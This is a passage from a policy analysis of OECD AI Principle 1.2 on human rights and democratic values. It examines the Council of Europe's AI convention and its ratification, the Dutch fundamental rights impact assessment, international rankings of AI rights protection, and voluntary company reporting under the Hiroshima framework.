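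The footnote to Article 8 is the best evidence of 1.2's influence, because "human determination" was the OECD's term in 2019, although UNESCO had also used it by the time the footnote was written. The Council of Europe took the explanatory report's most concrete passage on oversight from the EU. The passage recommends built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and overseers with the competence, training and authority to do the job. It repeats, with small changes, a sentence from recital 73 of the AI Act that was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

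Principle 1.2 may still have had a looser influence. Many of the governments negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty had already agreed in 2019 that AI should respect human rights and democratic values, which may have made the treaty easier to propose. But the Council would very likely have protected the same values without the principle. It has had its own human rights convention since 1950, and it issued a declaration on manipulative algorithms in February 2019, three months before the OECD adopted its principles.

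### What the treaty adds

Principle 1.2 describes how AI actors should behave, while the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI puts duties on states. They must ensure that AI activities within the Convention's scope respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention creates no new human rights, and a state may rely on its existing laws if they meet the Convention's requirements.

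The largest addition is a route for complaints. Under Article 14, states must ensure that authorities document systems that significantly affect human rights, give those affected enough information to contest a decision, and let them complain to a competent authority. Where AI substantially informs or takes decisions that affect human rights, Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which should include human review before or after the decision. Article 16 requires states to have risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law assessed before a system is used and, as appropriate, throughout its life. States must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. This partly meets EPIC's request to the OECD for "red lines", although each state decides for itself what is unacceptable.

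Each state that joins the treaty must also report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of all the member states, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty and can help settle disputes. Individuals cannot bring cases to it.

The welfare claimant would be better off under these rules than under 1.2. The agency is a public authority, its supplier works for it under contract, and the Council of Europe gives the distribution of welfare benefits as an example of a sensitive use. But the claimant has a right to enough information to contest a decision only if AI at least "substantially informed" it, and each state may define that phrase. A government could argue, as the agency did under 1.2, that the score informed only the choice of whom to investigate and that an official then decided on the evidence.

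### Companies and national security

The treaty is weaker on private companies that do not act for the state. Each government must declare whether it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations, and Ukraine chose other measures. The company that sells the voice-cloning tool could therefore face legal duties in Norway and a voluntary code in Ukraine, and both governments would be complying with the treaty.

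States need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. Other human rights law still applies to intelligence agencies, and the Convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Principle 1.2 has no such exceptions. It applies to an intelligence agency that runs a face recognition system, but the OECD cannot enforce it. To get a binding text, governments agreed to exempt some of the uses of AI that most worry human rights lawyers.

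### Five ratifications needed

The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Overheid.nl still listed that as the only ratification among 21 signatories on 23 October. The treaty could not have taken effect in November 2025, as some websites state, because nobody had ratified it by then.

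EU ratification changes less within the EU than one might expect, because under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will carry out the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. A claimant in the EU would therefore rely on those laws, including the duties for high-risk systems that the EU has just postponed.

The decision also makes the remaining ratifications harder to get. It provides that only the EU should become a party, not its 27 member states, all of which belong to the Council of Europe. The EU itself is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five needed but not towards the three that must come from members. If the EU fails to get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the Commission should propose that the member states join as well. But the Conference settles its voting rules only after the treaty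 is in force, which is too late to help bring it into force. In practice, the three ratifications must come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none had ratified by late October.

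## What governments and companies have done, and how it is measured

In its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD found that adherents had responded to Principle 1.2 with "primarily non-binding guidelines" and initiatives against bias, along with a few human rights impact assessments and quality labels. Korea wrote national AI ethics guidelines, Türkiye created a "Trust Stamp" for AI tools, and the US State Department advised companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities. Some measures had more force. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission made AI a priority in its investigations of unfair and deceptive practices, which the law already prohibited.

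As evidence on democratic values, the OECD listed the EU's AI Act, the Framework Convention and a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) points out that the bill failed to pass. The AI Act is in force, but the Convention still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect.

The OECD concluded from this material that "evidence indicates progress" on Principle 1.2. It used the same sentence about Principles 1.1 and 1.3 and at least two of the recommendations to governments, so readers can learn little about 1.2 in particular from it.

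### Counting policies

By January 2024, the OECD's database of national AI policies contained 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them, or about 18 each. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact point in each government to report new policies through a structured survey. In its 2024 report, the OECD treated the "wealth of policy initiatives" as proof of Adherents' commitment.

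The count is a fair measure of activity but a poor measure of whether rights are better protected. An ethics brochure and a statute can each count as one initiative. The total rises when more governments start reporting, even if none of them does anything new, and the number of reporting governments has grown since 2020. Officials fill in the survey about their own government's work, so they have little reason to mention failures such as a police force's faulty face recognition. The count also covers the whole Recommendation, and the OECD gives a subtotal for 1.1, on inclusive growth (more than 300 initiatives), but none for 1.2.

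Even a complete list of policies would not show what happens to people. Suppose a government publishes guidelines on fairness, funds research on bias and appoints an ethics council in the same year that its welfare agency starts using the risk score. The database could gain three entries. But to judge whether claimants are better off, one would need to know how many people with correct claims the agency investigates in each group, how many of them complain, and how often the agency reverses a decision. The survey has fields for a policy's description, budget and target groups, but none for these figures. The OECD noted that few governments had mechanisms to monitor and evaluate their AI strategies.

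### Is the Dutch assessment mandatory?

The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) is the most demanding measure among the OECD's examples for Principle 1.2. Utrecht University developed it in 2021 for the Dutch interior ministry. The Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) lists its four parts, which the welfare agency's risk score can illustrate.

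In the first part, the agency's team would state why it wants the score and which public values are at stake. In the second, it would examine the data, including the quality of the old case files, and then the algorithm's accuracy and whether anyone can explain its results. In the third, it would describe what investigators do with a high score, what effect this has, and how the agency will evaluate the system and tell people about it. In the fourth, it would identify the rights that the score infringes and any specific legislation, judge how serious the interference is, and decide whether it is justified.

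Principle 1.2 lacks the last step, in which a team using FRAIA has to weigh the harm to a right against the reason for causing it. Under the principle, an agency may list privacy and equality among its values and go no further. A team completes the FRAIA assessment successfully only if it has answered all the questions satisfactorily and the part on rights comes out positive. However, according to NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, the organisation planning the algorithm is responsible for the assessment. A team that wants its project to go ahead may therefore judge its own answers too leniently.

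The second version of the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) ends with the team's advice on whether to deploy the algorithm and on what conditions. It also covers algorithms that are not AI. This is useful because a simple rule written by an official can discriminate as badly as a trained model. It also means an agency cannot avoid the questions by arguing that its algorithm is not AI.

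The OECD overstates FRAIA's legal status in its 2024 report, which says the assessment is "now mandatory" when Dutch public authorities use algorithms. The claim may come from a parliamentary motion of March 2022, but a motion is a request to the government and creates no legal duty for public authorities. In *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2022) asked the government to require the assessment before anyone used an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to have the results published where possible. Parliament adopted the motion on 5 April, according to *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI*, a report by the civil society group ECNL. ECNL hoped the requirement would prevent a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents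 of fraud.

The government described a much narrower arrangement in a letter to the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025). In 2022, central government bodies had agreed to examine the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, using FRAIA "or a comparable instrument". This left out local authorities, systems already in use and algorithms that were not high-risk AI, so a municipal welfare office could have run its risk score without breaking the agreement. The government expected a legal duty under the EU's AI Act from August 2026, which the EU has since postponed.

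The trade magazine Computable reported that a large majority of Dutch members of parliament later supported another motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz, which called for making FRAIA compulsory for new high-risk algorithms in central government. It also reported that agencies made little use of the assessment or of the public register of algorithms.

Evidence on how well agencies carry out the assessment comes mainly from fifteen pilots in public bodies, described in a report by the Government of the Netherlands (2024). Some of the algorithms did not exist yet, some were under development and others were already in use. Participants often came away with a good impression despite earlier scepticism, but they also found that the assessment took a lot of time and that its purpose needed explaining (PONT Data&Privacy, *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*). Utrecht University or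 a government IT team guided each pilot, so an agency working alone may do worse. Participants' approval also does not show that the assessment protected anyone. Better evidence would be the number of agencies that changed or abandoned an algorithm because of it.

Muis, Kamphorst and Straatman (2025) note in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* that more public organisations have sought experience with FRAIA since 2021.

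### Three indices

The OECD released its own index, the OECD.AI Index, in February 2026. It combines indicators from the policy database with new metrics to "track progress in implementing the OECD AI Recommendation". According to the OECD's description, it focuses on the five recommendations to governments, which make up half of the Recommendation and do not include Principle 1.2. Some indicators on the policy environment may touch on rights, but a country could still score well by training engineers and building data centres while its police misused face recognition.

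Two non-governmental organisations have tried to measure something closer to Principle 1.2. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, has rated countries on AI and democratic values every year since 2021, starting with 30 countries and 12 metrics. The fifth edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), covers 80 countries and draws on contributions from more than 1,000 participants in CAIDP's policy clinics. Canada, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom lead the ranking. Yoder, the report's editor-in-chief, and Randolph, CAIDP's associate director, see near-global agreement on principles such as fairness and accountability, and consider slow implementation and enforcement the main remaining problem.

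Yoder and Randolph write that the OECD principles "figure prominently" in CAIDP's evaluation. The index is therefore relevant to 1.2, but a government may gain credit for endorsing a text as well as for acting on it. Canada is among the leaders even though its main AI bill failed. CAIDP also campaigns for some of the things it assesses, including ratification of the Framework Convention, and its account of the treaty is unreliable. Yoder and Randolph wrote in May 2025 that the Convention "went into force", although nobody had ratified it by then. One error does not discredit a work with over 7,000 footnotes, but this one matters in an index of legal commitments because it treats signing a treaty as being bound by it.

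The second Global Index on Responsible AI is broader and is designed to separate commitments from practice more clearly. The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank that publishes it, summarised the results in a press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Researchers turned international commitments, including the OECD principles and UNESCO's Recommendation, into indicators, then hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The experts looked for laws and policies, signs that governments had carried them out, and the involvement of civil society.

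The average score was about 35 out of 100. Where a country had a relevant policy or law, the experts found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases. A list of policies can therefore include many with no evidence of implementation, but the 55% figure can't be applied directly to the OECD's 850 initiatives because the two projects count different things.

Several results bear directly on the words of 1.2:

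- **Labour rights:** 39 countries had a framework to protect workers, whereas 72 had one for retraining them.
- **Misinformation:** 49 countries had a framework on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence.
- **Misuse by governments:** the experts found credible evidence of it in 35 countries.
- **Disclosure:** only 18% of countries required public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. This was the weakest result for government use of AI, and it affects the other rights as well, because a benefit claimant can hardly object to a risk score that she does not know exists.

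These figures are more informative than a count of initiatives, but with one expert per country, differences in scores may partly reflect differences between experts. A government that publishes little about its work will also seem inactive. And because the index counts budgets and consultations as signs of implementation, a country can be credited with implementing a policy before anyone benefits from it.

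The two independent rankings also differ. Norway comes first in the Global Index with 75 points, followed by Italy, Ireland, France and the Netherlands. Canada and Korea, two of CAIDP's five leaders, have 55 and 48, which puts Korea behind the Kyrgyz Republic at 52. The difference is more likely to come from what the two organisations reward than from the slightly different periods they cover. A government that wants to claim success under Principle 1.2 can cite whichever ranking places it higher.

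### What companies report

Principle 1.2 is about the conduct of AI actors, so government policies are only indirect evidence of whether they follow it. Companies describe their own practices through the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which the OECD runs at the G7's request. They report how they apply a code of conduct that builds on the OECD principles, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

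Reporting is voluntary. When the OECD (2026) launched the current version on 28 May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to submit a report. It received 31 between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, and it published four more in November. The OECD's list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged to report but had no 2026 report on the list by 19 November. They have until 15 January 2027 to submit one for the OECD's next analysis.

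The clearest early results concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those describe specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight say they assess the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. Assessing the model alone would miss differences that matter for human oversight. For example, a language model that drafts a letter to a benefit claimant poses little danger if an official reads the letter first, but much more if it can also stop the payment.

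The OECD also interviewed 25 organisations about AI agents for a separate report in September 2026. None of them let agents act without restrictions, according to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026). They usually limited an agent's tasks and required a person to approve actions that cannot be undone, such as making a payment or deleting data. As described, these controls go further than Principle 1.2 does. But the researchers had approached 74 organisations, and those with careless controls were presumably less willing to discuss them. The interviews also cannot show whether the people who approve payments notice the ones they should reject.

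The Hiroshima framework is less helpful on human rights. Its seven themes include information security and incident management, but not human rights. In the first version, the theme with the closest name, "advancing human and global interests", was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI and helping users understand it. Companies can still discuss threats to people's rights when they describe how they identify risks.

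The reports are also hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the 24 reports available by late November 2025, and drew on a survey of people who work on AI and interviews with some of them. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. The researchers thought writing a report had helped companies internally, but they found it unclear who the reports were for and wanted stronger verification.

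The 2026 version partly solves the first problem, since several questions now have boxes to tick as well as space for explanation. The second problem remains because the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" answers before publication, although organisations must attest that they are accurate to the best of their knowledge. A ticked box therefore shows only that a company claims to have a safeguard. That claim may still be useful if a customer or regulator later finds that the company does not have it.

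### A useful reference, but for what?

By April 2026 the Recommendation had 49 Adherents, according to *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation by the law firm White & Case. The firm notes that the AI principles of the OECD, the United Nations and the G7 impose no legal obligations on businesses. It says the principles should at least encourage consistency between countries, but "in practice this does not seem to have worked". A company that operates internationally still faces statutes in some places, executive orders or voluntary guidance in others, and several definitions of AI.

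In the 2024 report, the OECD calls its principles a "significant and useful international reference" for national policy. It cites the cross-sectoral principles of Israel and the United Kingdom, which resemble its own, and the national strategies of Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye, whose governments said they had drawn on the Recommendation.

The United Kingdom shows how both claims can be true. Its government adopted five principles that reflect the OECD's and asked existing regulators to apply them, without creating new legal duties. White & Case warns that the regulators may interpret them differently. If they do, the OECD's text would have been a useful reference for the ministry that wrote the British principles, but a bank and a hospital could still work under different ideas of fairness.

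Neither side shows what the Recommendation caused. White & Case does not consider that national laws might have diverged even more without it. The OECD relies largely on what governments say about their own strategies, and a ministry can cite 1.2 in a document it would have written anyway. A case in which a government or company changed a plan because of the principle would be better evidence, but the OECD's evidence on 1.2 includes none.

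Adherents' answers to the OECD's survey partly support the critics on enforcement. Most reported benefits from the Recommendation, but the main difficulty they mentioned was turning its values into practical measures. Some asked for detailed guidance, and some for ways to monitor and benchmark implementation. The OECD has since tried to meet the first request with its due diligence guidance of February 2026, which the unions found too general. Unlike 1.2, the guidance includes providing or helping to provide a remedy when a company has caused harm, but neither is binding.

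The second request is still largely unmet for Principle 1.2 because the OECD's new index concentrates on the other half of the Recommendation. The digital policy committee's next report to the Council is due by May 2029. Unless the committee starts collecting evidence on outcomes before then, the report will again depend mainly on governments' descriptions of their own policies.
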